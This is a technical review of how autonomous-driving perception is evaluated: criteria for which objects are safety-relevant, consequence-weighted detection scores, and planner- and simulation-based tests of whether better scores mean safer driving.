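Mori and colleagues started from German traffic law, under which drivers also have duties towards vehicles behind and alongside them. The legal requirements depend on how the two vehicles are moving relative to each other. Their method, SACRED, treats an object as irrelevant only if it cannot restrict the ego vehicle's safe actions, even in the worst case.

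| Ego vehicle | Other vehicle | What the ego vehicle must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches the other | Moves away | Stop if the other brakes suddenly |
| Moves away | Approaches | Avoid hindering the other by braking needlessly or driving too slowly |
| Approaches | Approaches | Come to a standstill before the other reaches it |
| Moves away | Moves away | The same, in case the other reverses direction |
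| Any direction | Approaches in a lane the ego vehicle might enter | Merge without hindering the other |

Each requirement becomes a distance formula similar to that of RSS, but with harsher assumptions. For motorways, Mori and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, typical of a surprised human driver, and guaranteed braking of 7 m/s². They also assumed that either vehicle may accelerate at 10 m/s² in any direction, roughly the limit of tyre grip. For the stationary car above, these values give 98 m instead of 26 m, before adding the size of the vehicles. Much of the difference comes from assuming that the ego vehicle doubles its speed to 30 m/s before it brakes, which no ordinary car could do in 1.5 seconds.

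Mori and colleagues applied SACRED to 348,000 labelled boxes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Vehicles that the ego vehicle was following were relevant up to about 250 m away, and other vehicles up to about 400 m. The sensors used to record Cirrus, a dataset made for motorway driving, have a range of 250 m. The filmed stretches of road were only about 420 m long, so the true limits may be further out. The team does not report what share of the boxes SACRED discarded.

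*SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) extended the method to urban driving by adding rules for junctions and for passing a stationary obstacle in the oncoming lane. The passing rule was left out of the test because it requires a view of several hundred metres, far beyond the labels in most datasets, and matters only if the ego vehicle intends to pass. On the nuScenes validation data, the remaining criteria discarded only 10% of the objects in an area from 20 m behind the ego vehicle to 80 m ahead and 50 m to either side.

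Storms and colleagues then tested whether those 10% of objects were irrelevant, using a neural network that predicts how people drive. They reasoned that removing objects that don't matter to a driver should not make the network's predictions worse. Removing the 10% left the distribution of prediction errors statistically unchanged. As a control, they removed all vehicles within 2 m of the ego vehicle's line of travel. These made up only 5% of the objects, but removing them clearly changed the distribution.

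The control shows that the test can detect a gross mistake. It is much weaker evidence about rare dangers, because nuScenes contains mostly uneventful driving. A car that would matter only if it swerved has little effect on the average error in recordings where it didn't swerve.

### Reachable sets and perception zones

RSS assumes that road users behave in particular ways. Two cars side by side won't collide if both brake in a straight line, but they may if one swerves. A reachable set allows for swerving because it contains all the positions a road user could occupy within a time horizon, given limits on acceleration. Two road users cannot collide within that horizon if their reachable sets never overlap at the same moment.

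The limits determine how useful the result is. Kaul and colleagues enclose each vehicle in an ellipse that moves at the vehicle's current velocity and grows with time. After τ seconds, its half-width is

W/2 + ½ × a × τ²

where W is the vehicle's width and a its greatest sideways acceleration. With their values of 1.8 m and 2 m/s², the half-width is 1.9 m after one second and 25.9 m after five. Two cars driving abreast can therefore be 50 m apart and still count as a possible collision. The growth does not depend on speed, so even a parked car can slide sideways in this model. Among the missed cars in nuScenes that the method rated critical, about 90% were off the ego vehicle's path, with median sideways distances of more than 20 m.

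*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes an approach that uses maps to restrict the automated vehicle's reachable set to its lane. This makes the set smaller, but it no longer covers a vehicle that leaves the lane.

A more realistic model of steering also makes the set smaller. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) used such a model to define perception zones, the regions in which a detector must perform well. They call a zone complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains only such objects. They argue that completeness is essential, whereas an unsound zone only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

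The method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from every state in which two vehicles are touching. A grid of 7.2 million cells covers their relative position, relative heading and speeds. For each cell, the solver stores the smallest gap the vehicles could reach if both steered towards each other. A negative value means they could collide, so the object belongs in the zone. Computing the grid took 228 seconds, and each object's lookup then took about 4.5 milliseconds.

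Topan and colleagues tested the zones on phantom vehicles (false positives), not on missed vehicles. They counted a phantom as critical if the ego vehicle could still reach it while braking at 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. A real vehicle might brake harder than that for such a phantom, and a driver behind could run into it. The next table compares their results with those of Kaul and colleagues, who also tested a tighter filter that projects a single path for each vehicle. All the figures come from nuScenes.

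| Filter | Errors it was applied to | Share kept as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance circle (Topan and colleagues) | 4,644 phantom vehicles | 6.6% |
| Hamilton-Jacobi zone (Topan and colleagues) | The same | 0.75% |
| Growing ellipses (Kaul and colleagues) | Phantom vehicles / missed vehicles | 93% / 98% |
| Single projected path (Kaul and colleagues) | The same | 1% / 2% |

The stopping-distance circle kept 305 phantoms but still left out 13 of the 35 that the Hamilton-Jacobi zone marked as critical, so a larger zone is not necessarily safer. The gap between 0.75% and 93% is more striking because both figures come from reachability analysis of phantom vehicles in the same dataset. The two teams used different detectors, and Kaul and colleagues counted phantoms over their whole duration, not frame by frame. The models also differ greatly. In the Hamilton-Jacobi zone, a car has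 to roll forward to move sideways, and the calculation ends when the ego vehicle has stopped, whereas the ellipses always grow for up to five seconds.

A zone can shrink further if the planner's next manoeuvre is known. Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, included only collisions that could happen while the ego vehicle completed a given manoeuvre. This cut the zone to 30% of its original volume for a lane change and 24% for a right-angle turn. They then ran 22,944 simulated trials in which another car tried to hit the ego vehicle. The zone predicted every collision in the lane-change trials, but 0.2% of the turning trials produced a collision it had failed to predict. The zones are complete in theory, and Topan and colleagues attribute the failures to the coarse numerical grid. They calculate that a margin of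 1.34 m would have covered every failure.

### Pedestrians, who can turn on the spot

Most of these formulas describe vehicles, which cannot suddenly move sideways, whereas a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a roughly circular zone around each pedestrian, shifted slightly forward because people are more likely to keep going than to turn back. It assumes pedestrians move at a brisk 2.8 m/s and marks a pedestrian as critical if this zone overlaps with the area the ego vehicle could reach. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the ego vehicle's braking distance is critical even if the two areas don't overlap.

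The comparison of the criteria used 5.46 million labelled objects from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes. Precision and recall measure how well each criterion identified the critical pedestrians.

| Criterion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| RSS | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| SACRED | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| New pedestrian criterion | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The new criterion has the best balance of the two, but it misses more than half of the critical pedestrians, so by Topan's standard of completeness it could not be the sole basis for a safety requirement. The comparison also depends on the definition of "critical", and there is no agreed one. Gamerdinger and colleagues built their labels partly from RSS, TTC and a crash index, and partly from a calculation that, much like the new criterion, allows pedestrians to walk in any direction. A high score may therefore mean only that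 two similar formulas give similar results. A machine-learning model that they trained on these labels for all types of road user reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94, but these scores may likewise reflect only agreement with the formulas behind the labels.

The labels exclude SACRED because it had marked nearly 100% of objects as critical. That figure is hard to reconcile with its recall of 0.80, since a criterion that marks almost everyone can't miss a fifth of the critical pedestrians. Either way, more than nine in ten of the pedestrians it marked were not critical by these labels. SACRED was designed for motorways, which partly explains the poor result.

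### What the guarantees depend on

A zone includes every relevant object only if the vehicle performs as assumed. Topan and colleagues assume that braking begins within 0.5 seconds, but Uber's software in Tempe delayed emergency braking by one second. At 72 km/h, the extra half second adds 10 m to the stopping distance, so the zone would wrongly exclude an object in those 10 m as irrelevant. Mori and colleagues warn that their braking values do not hold on icy or oily roads. Topan and colleagues also exclude hidden road users, so a child behind a parked van needs a separate safeguard.

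Engineers can widen every limit to cover such cases, but then the criterion no longer separates important errors from harmless ones. In the earlier example, detector A missed two parked cars 60 m away, while detector B missed the car directly ahead and a pedestrian at the kerb. If the parked cars were ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, they would be outside the RSS distance of 26 m but well inside SACRED's 98 m. Under SACRED, the detectors would be tied again because each would have missed two relevant objects.

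The calculations also determine only what a system must perceive, not how well, a distinction that Mori and colleagues make themselves. Uber's SUV needed about 42 m to stop, so the rule for people on the road would have made the woman in Tempe relevant from about 84 m. The SUV had already detected her by that distance, but it lacked a stable estimate of where she was going, and none of these formulas specifies how accurate such an estimate must be. Some researchers look to human vision for that kind of requirement.

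## Re-scoring detectors on recorded drives

Sorting objects into relevant and irrelevant still gives every missed relevant object the same weight. Several research teams have therefore run a detector on a recorded dataset, matched its output to the labels as usual, and then weighted errors by their likely consequences. This takes little more work than computing AP, and it could distinguish between detectors A and B in the earlier example.

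### Giving each object a weight

Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate an object's weight from its distance to the ego vehicle, the distance at which it would pass if both kept their present velocity, and the time until it passes. Each of these quantities, x, becomes a score

1 − x² / Z²

which is 1 when x is zero and stays at 0 once x exceeds a chosen limit Z. With D, P and T for the scores for distance, passing distance and time, the object's weight is

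κ = 1 − (1 − D) × (1 − P) × (1 − T)

so one high score is enough for a high weight.

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all labelled objects. The numerator uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed, so a detector scores lower if it finds an oncoming car but underestimates its speed. Reliability-weighted precision applies the weights to false positives, so a phantom car just ahead lowers the score more than one at the edge of the scene. Critical average precision is the area under the curve formed by these two measures.

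The formula can give surprising weights. One of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's illustrations uses limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds. With these limits and an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, a car parked 45 m ahead and 5 m to the side gets a weight of 0.99, because the ego vehicle will soon pass close to it. A car 25 m ahead in the same lane, driving at exactly the same speed as the ego vehicle, gets only 0.31. If the gap starts to close, however slowly, that weight jumps to 1, because the formula then predicts an eventual collision. Many city streets are lined with parked cars, so a detector can get much of its safety-weighted recall from objects that need no reaction.

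### Letting the worst miss dominate

A weighted average can still hide one fatal miss among many good detections. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues first published in 2020, uses multiplication to address this. Its base score for detection is the mean of two numbers. The first is the average IoU of the matched boxes, with stricter requirements for nearby objects. The second is 1 minus the ratio of misses and phantom detections to labelled objects. Tracking has a similar base score.

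If the detector misses an object that is within its RSS distance, or soon will be, the method estimates the impact speed and multiplies the base score by a factor for the probable harm:

| Probable result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

Only the worst miss in each frame counts. Another factor penalises late detection. It starts to fall when an object has been in the critical area undetected for 0.1 seconds, and reaches zero when the delay equals the ego vehicle's braking time, which is about 2.1 seconds at 15 m/s with braking of 7 m/s².

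Volk and colleagues raised the speeds in one KITTI scene to produce a collision. A detector found five of the scene's nine objects with no false positives, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, which reduced the safety score to 0. A detector that missed all nine objects would also have scored 0, so the method can show that a detector's performance on a frame is unacceptable, but not whether a new version performs better.

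*EPSM*, published in December 2025 by members of the same research group, replaces the four factors with injury models fitted to accident data. For a pedestrian of age A hit at V km/h, the log-odds of death are

−8.09 + 0.0012 V² + 0.0525 A

At 50 km/h, the estimated risk of death is 5% for a 40-year-old pedestrian and 29% for an 80-year-old, so a tester has to know or assume each pedestrian's age. The method multiplies the severity of the possible collision by the object's criticality, which for vehicles depends mainly on the time until a collision or near miss. When combining the errors in a frame, it counts the worst one 16 times, the next worst four times and each of the others once.

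EPSM also scores lane detection, because a vehicle that misjudges its lane may drive towards an object it has missed. It combines the two scores with a formula that gives more weight to the lower one. If object detection scores 0.9 and lane detection 0.3, the combined score is 0.39, whereas a simple mean would be 0.6. A final adjustment lowers the score further if a missed object lies inside a wrongly detected lane.

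The test used 159 of the simulated crashes in DeepAccident. For objects, the mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.974, while the mean safety score was 0.697. The overall safety score, which includes lane detection, averaged 0.552 because lane detection did worse. In one scenario, the system failed to detect a car approaching from the left until the collision. The safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

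The team generated the misses in this test with a statistical sensor model instead of a real detector so that it could create dangerous errors on purpose. The test therefore shows that the score changes in response to such errors, but not how often real detectors make them or whether the score would rank real detectors differently.

### Measuring the edge that the planner needs

The scores so far mostly start from a count of found and missed objects, but a detector can also find a car and place its nearest edge half a metre too far away. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a study from Waymo and Google, proposes measuring that edge directly. For each object, the method calculates two distances from the object's boundary to the ego vehicle, one along the direction of travel and one sideways. The support distance error is the larger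 of the errors in these two distances. If a system detects only the rear of the truck mentioned earlier, the error is zero for a vehicle directly behind it.

Deng and colleagues combined all the lidar points recorded on an object over time to obtain its true boundary. Measured against this boundary, even hand-labelled boxes were wrong by an average of 6 cm within 5 m of the ego vehicle and 13 cm at 20 to 40 m, because cars aren't perfect rectangles.

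They then looked at cases in which either the true shapes or the boxes of a detector called PV-RCNN overlapped with an enlarged ego vehicle. When the two agreed on the overlap, the mean IoU was 0.903 and the mean support distance error was 11 cm. When they disagreed, the mean IoU was practically the same (0.904), but the mean support distance error was 16 cm. The IoU result is a useful warning that the metric can miss such disagreements. The larger support distance error is less surprising, since a wrong overlap is itself an error about where the boundary lies.

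The score for ranking detectors accepts detections with a support distance error below 20 cm and weights objects by the inverse cube of their distance. An object 5 m away therefore counts 64 times as much as one 20 m away.

*Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to tracking by comparing the corners of each box that are closest to the ego vehicle. Among the pairs that this rule matched and accepted, 47% of cars and 75% of pedestrians failed an IoU threshold of 0.7. This shows how much the matching rule affects the number of misses, but the comparison favours the new rule because it tolerates errors of up to 2.5 m for cars, and because the IoU threshold for pedestrians is stricter than the 0.5 that Waymo uses.

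### Converting errors into braking and steering

An engineer may find a safety score of 0.55 hard to interpret. In 2026, Kaul and colleagues proposed effort-based metrics that instead use physical units to estimate how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake or steer because of an error.

Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) applies to missed objects. Suppose a detector misses a stationary car at distance R while the ego vehicle travels at speed v. With reaction time t and braking a, the ego vehicle just stops in time if its stopping distance, given earlier, equals R. Solving for a gives

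a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

With v = 15 m/s and t = 0.3 seconds, the demand rises quickly as the miss continues. Each row in the table is one second later than the row above.

| Distance to the missed car | Braking needed | Rating by Kaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 2.2 m/s² | Moderate |
| 40 m | 3.2 m/s² | Moderate |
| 25 m | 5.5 m/s² | Critical |
| 10 m | 20.5 m/s² | Imminent; capped at 10 m/s² |

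MDR is the highest deceleration required while the detector misses the object. If the detector first reports the car at 25 m, MDR is 5.5 m/s², which most cars can manage on a dry road. A second later, braking can no longer prevent the collision. AP would record the same missed car in all these frames. For moving objects, the method also accounts for their speed and acceleration.

False Speed Reduction (FSR) scores a phantom by multiplying the average braking it would require by how long it lasts. In one nuScenes recording, the tracker AB3DMOT reported a nonexistent object 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 seconds while the ego vehicle travelled at about 8 m/s. The phantom never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), almost the vehicle's entire speed. A single-frame score would not show how much such a mild error can add up over time.

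FSR is a sum that keeps growing for as long as a phantom lasts, because the recorded car never reacted to it. It therefore does not forecast how much speed a vehicle would lose, and its highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. FSR can also score a long phantom that calls for gentle braking above a short one that calls for hard braking. In one scene, a phantom that called for 1.5 m/s² over 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that called for 6.4 m/s² over 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. Passengers might find the long phantom more annoying, but the short one is more dangerous for a driver following close behind.

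Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. With y for the sideways distance still to be gained and T for the time until the predicted collision, it is

a = 2y / (T − t)²

Two cars 1.8 m wide need 2.3 m between their centres to pass with a margin of 0.5 m. If a missed car is directly ahead and the collision is two seconds away, LEA is 1.6 m/s². Steering can be much easier than braking. For one lead car that a detector missed for 38 frames, MDR reached the cap of 10 m/s² while LEA was only 0.5 m/s². But the LEA formula does not include lanes or other traffic, so the swerve may lead into another car.

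Across nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65 to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose, so by this measure they would have required little or no reaction. This supports the complaint that plain error counts exaggerate danger. The true share may be higher for missed cars, because the growing ellipses described earlier included many cars far from the ego vehicle's path.

MDR can also understate the danger of a missed detection, because human drivers were controlling the recorded cars. On Argoverse 2, the detector BEVFusion missed a vehicle in the ego vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds. MDR peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles slowed down and stopped, but a vehicle that relied on BEVFusion might have kept going.

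### Which detectors change places

A new score helps most in choosing a detector when it changes the ranking for a good reason. Volk and colleagues compared three image-based detectors on KITTI and three simulated roads. Each cell in the table gives mAP followed by the safety score.

| Detector | KITTI | Motorway | Crossing | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
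| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

On KITTI and at the crossing, the best detector stays first and the other two swap places. On the motorway, RRC rises from last to first even though it found only 4% of the objects, because it found more of those that could lead to a collision. Still, all three motorway scores fall in the range that the authors label "insufficient, high risk of fatality". RRC also rises from last to first on the country road, but that scenario contains only two objects.

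Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to be within 0.5 m of the labelled centre, the ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations. With a tolerance of 4 m, it differed in 1,425. Seven of the nine detectors were variants of one lidar network and already had similar scores, so small differences could change the ranking. In one of the combinations with the largest changes, the leader by AP lost first place by 0.7895 to 0.7903. At the 0.5 m tolerance, the two camera-based detectors scored far below the others and stayed in the last two places in every combination.

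In the test by Deng and colleagues, the best two of four detectors kept their places and the other two swapped. PointPillars, which was especially accurate at close range, scored 0.817 against PV-RCNN's 0.808, although its ordinary AP was much lower (0.720 against 0.797). Weighting ordinary AP by distance left the order unchanged, so the swap depended on the new error measure as well as the weighting. PointPillars moved ahead only when the weights fell with the cube of distance.

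For the effort-based metrics, it is possible to compare the totals with a simple count of errors. The table covers cars only.

| Dataset and system | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| nuScenes, CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes, BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |
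| Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 21,214 | 56,614 | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2, CenterPoint | 8,162 | 16,419 | 108,054 | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2, BEVFusion | 8,617 | 19,261 | 7,490 | 1,780 |

Total MDR ranks the systems in the same order as the number of misses, for both cars and trucks on both datasets, so the braking calculation adds nothing to a count of misses when choosing between these three systems. FSR changes one result: on nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, but those phantoms would have required more braking in total. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT did better on both measures.

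All three systems ran at the same low confidence threshold of 0.1, which partly explains the very large number of phantom detections. Kaul and colleagues warn that a different threshold could change the comparison, because each detector assigns confidence differently.

### Who chooses the weights

Critics can object that these scores replace one arbitrary choice, counting every object equally, with many others. Volk and colleagues got the factors 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into even steps. Deng and colleagues set their 20 cm limit at twice the average error of hand-labelled boxes. The verbal rating for scores between 0.4 and 0.6 was "good, low probability of minor injuries" in 2020, but EPSM changes "good" to "bad" and keeps the rest.

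Some choices have a firmer basis. The MDR ratings follow an established scale from comfortable to emergency braking, and the FSR limit for the most serious phantoms is somewhat above the speed loss that the car safety programme Euro NCAP uses to identify false emergency braking. But the formulas for deciding which objects are critical often disagree. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested existing formulas against their own labels for all types of road user. RSS, which Volk's score uses to determine which misses to penalise, did best, with an F1 of only 0.35.

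More seriously, few teams have checked whether a better score leads to safer driving. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, make this criticism of the field, including their own earlier work. They partly tested the link on ten nuScenes sequences, measuring how far detection errors shift a planner's likely path. Removing objects with low weights improved the median for one lidar detector from 22.7 to 9.0, where 0 is perfect. Keeping every object with a high weight, even when the detector was unsure of it, worsened the median to 27.3 because it restored many false detections. In one scene, however, it recovered a bus that the detector would otherwise have discarded. Scores on this measure improve as the path gets closer to the one planned with perfect perception, which is not always the safest path.

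*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes an exception, a geometric score that its designers compared with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. New scores also have to improve on ordinary detection scores, which *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found to correlate strongly with simulated driving results.

Kaul and colleagues reply that their metrics are for screening errors and finding failures to study, not for certifying safety. This use is reasonable, because no engineer can inspect 40,000 phantoms, and sorting them by FSR puts many of the serious ones near the top even if the formula is crude. But an engineer who opened only the cases rated critical would have skipped the vehicle that BEVFusion missed for 16 seconds, so any such review should include a random sample of the low-scoring errors. Pedestrians need separate checks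 too, because the published comparisons of critical average precision, support distance error and the effort-based metrics covered only vehicles.

In 2022, Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommended setting the limits according to the intended use and then choosing the detector with the highest critical average precision. Using the scores for screening does not justify using them to choose a detector. For that choice, the detectors' ranking should at least stay the same across all limits that are plausible for the intended use. In the 2022 test, the order of the two best detectors depended on the limits.

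## Whether a better perception score means safer driving

An engineer who picks a detector by its score assumes that a higher score means safer driving. Testing that assumption requires a planner, because a detector does not steer or brake. Some researchers compare the paths a planner chooses with and without the detector's errors. Others let the planner drive in simulation and count collisions.

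### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) ran the same planner twice on each moment of a recorded drive, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output. Their planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It uses the map and the objects from the last two seconds to estimate where a human driver would take the ego vehicle over the next four seconds. It divides the surroundings into squares 30 cm wide and estimates the probability that the vehicle will be in each square at each quarter of a second.

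Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two forecasts over all time steps k:

PKL = Σₖ D(Pₖ ‖ Qₖ), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

P holds the probabilities based on the labelled objects, Q those based on the detected objects, and i runs over the squares. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse. Suppose there are only two squares, one the ego vehicle reaches if it brakes for a pedestrian and one it reaches if it drives on. With the labelled objects, the planner gives braking a probability of 90%. If a small position error lowers this to 80%, D is 0.04. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability drops to 10%, D is 1.76.

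PKL needs no hand-set weights for distance or speed, because the planner has learned which objects affect driving. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS hardly depended on which five they chose, whereas PKL rose if the vehicles were close or fast. They also found that a leading lidar detector got its worst PKL score when it reported a phantom object directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. At its best-scoring moment, the detector falsely detected several pedestrians, but this didn't affect the plan because the ego vehicle was waiting at a traffic light.

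The team then showed crowd workers pairs of short animations from 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS differed on which errors were more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is modest evidence, because the team had to adapt NDS, a score for whole datasets, to two-second clips, and some comments suggested that workers had not understood what a false positive was. The workers were also judging only how dangerous the errors looked.

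In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. The correlation between the PKL and mAP rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order, but it was only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45. Both scores therefore identify the poor detectors, but they often rank the good ones differently.

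In the same analysis, the mAP of the camera-based MonoDIS fell from 0.30 to 0.08 at night, yet its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22, probably because emptier roads make planning easier. PKL can therefore compare two detectors on the same drives, but not one detector by day and by night. The ranking of detectors also depended on the confidence threshold for cars. The lidar detector Noah had a better (lower) PKL than MEGVII at a threshold of 0.3 (0.71 against 0.77), but a worse one at 0.2 (0.93 against 0.85). In another test, Guo and colleagues placed a ring of phantom cars 3 m from the ego vehicle, and PKL improved from 217 with ten phantoms to 179 with thirty.

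Some of this behaviour comes from the planner, which has no route information and so cannot determine whether the ego vehicle is about to turn left or right. A different planner might rank the same detectors differently. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes its own planner-based score, acknowledges this and recommends comparing scores only when they are computed with the same well-tested planner. Deng and colleagues gave the same problem as a reason for measuring box edges instead. Dependence on the planner is less of a problem for a manufacturer, who wants to know how a detector will work with one particular planner, than for a public leaderboard. But the manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison after every major change to the planner.

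In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's 2024 navigation test, the lidar detector REG had an AP of 0.45 and a median PKL of 22.7, while the camera-based FCOS3D had a lower AP of 0.32 but a much better PKL of 0.99. They conclude that AP is a poor guide to how well a detector supports driving, but the result looks too extreme to justify that. REG's mean PKL was 79, whereas an empty object list scores about 55 on the full nuScenes validation set. A working lidar detector is unlikely to be less useful than no detector, so REG's output may have contained a systematic fault that doesn't lower AP, such as wrong headings.

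Their finding that a planner benefits when irrelevant objects are removed also depends mainly on REG, because the same filtering barely changed FCOS3D's mean PKL, from 4.10 to 4.08. They chose the filter settings that gave the best PKL on the same ten sequences, so the filter was very unlikely to worsen the result.

### Sixteen detectors in simulated traffic

PKL is still computed from recordings of human drivers. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier and colleagues let the detectors' errors affect how the simulated car drove. They trained eight lidar-based designs on CARLA simulator data and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They then ran each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic, always with the same tracker and the same planner, PlanT.

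The next table contains Pearson correlations, which reach 1 when the points lie on a straight line. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. Planner displacement is the distance between the path planned from the labelled objects and the path planned from the detections.

| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
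|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Planner displacement, average over the path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Planner displacement, end of the path | 0.703 | 0.653 |
| AP weighted by inverse distance | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |

This result is the best answer so far to critics of the standard scores. AP gives no extra weight to dangerous objects, yet it correlated with collisions almost as strongly as NDS and clearly more strongly than planner displacement. The same planner produced the displacement scores and did the driving, so their weaker result can't be explained by the usual objection that the scoring planner differs from the one in the car. Displacement may do worse because it treats opposite errors alike. A path that stops 5 m too early for an object that isn't there has the same displacement as one that continues 5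 m into a missed car, though only the second causes a collision. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, which compares probabilities instead of single paths, so its link to collisions remains open.

The results also give the critics some support. Weighting objects by inverse distance, one of the simplest consequence-based weights, raised the correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955 but lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, since a vehicle that stops for everything nearby has few collisions but doesn't get far. Testers therefore have to decide which outcome they want to predict before choosing a perception score.

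The advantage of NDS over AP comes partly from its matching rule. With all its error terms switched off, NDS still correlated at 0.82 with the driving score, compared with 0.80 for AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Either score takes about four minutes to calculate, whereas driving the 36 routes takes three days per detector on one graphics card. A team comparing many versions of a detector therefore has good reason to use the quick scores first.

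The experiment probably produced higher correlations than would be found in practice. The team calculated the scores from logs of the same drives in which the collisions happened, so if a detector missed a car and the ego vehicle hit it, that one event lowered AP and raised the collision count. A manufacturer usually has a score from one set of recordings and wants to predict safety on other roads. The simulator also gave the planner its lane and the state of the traffic lights, so fewer things besides the detector could go wrong.

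Sixteen detectors are also too few for fine comparisons. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.907, and about 0.44 to 0.92 for 0.770. These ranges are too narrow, because the formula treats two versions of the same design as independent. The difference of 0.004 between NDS and AP on collisions is too small to show which correlates better.

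### Boxes too near and boxes too far

A box placed 1 m too close to the ego vehicle may cause early braking, while one placed 1 m too far away may cause a collision. AP and NDS penalise the two errors equally. In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) proposed a score that penalises only the second error. Its two "uncompromising spatial constraints" (USC) require that, seen from the ego vehicle, the predicted box covers the whole object and its near side is no farther away than the object's.

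The first constraint becomes a ratio called IoGT. It is the area in which the predicted and labelled boxes overlap in the vehicle's view, divided by the area of the labelled box. For the second, the method takes three points on each box as seen from above: the nearest point and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. With g for the distance to a labelled point and p for the distance to the matching predicted point, the average distance ratio is

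ADR = (product of g / max(p, g) over the three points)^(1/3)

and the score for the box is

USC = IoGT × ADR

If all three points are 10 m away and the detector places them at 11 m, ADR is 0.91. If it places them at 9 m, ADR is 1. With 90% of the object covered, USC is 0.82 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. Averaging USC over matched boxes and then over classes gives mAUSC. On its own, mAUSC would favour very large boxes and would not penalise missed objects, so the final score, NDS-USC, is the mean of mAUSC and NDS.

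Liao and colleagues tested 12 camera-based detectors in a simulated car park. As the vehicle drove to a parking space, a pedestrian crossed its path. The vehicle braked fully if the detector reported anything within braking range. Each detector completed 100 runs with different pedestrians, timings and lighting.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
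| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

The scenario favours the new score. A box placed too near the vehicle triggers the brakes early, which prevents collisions, and the test doesn't penalise braking too early or for no reason. On a motorway with traffic close behind, the same error would create a risk. The vehicle also had no planner beyond the braking rule. With 12 detectors, the 95% intervals are about 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP, which overlap widely. Ten of the 12 were retrained versions of a single detector, PGD.

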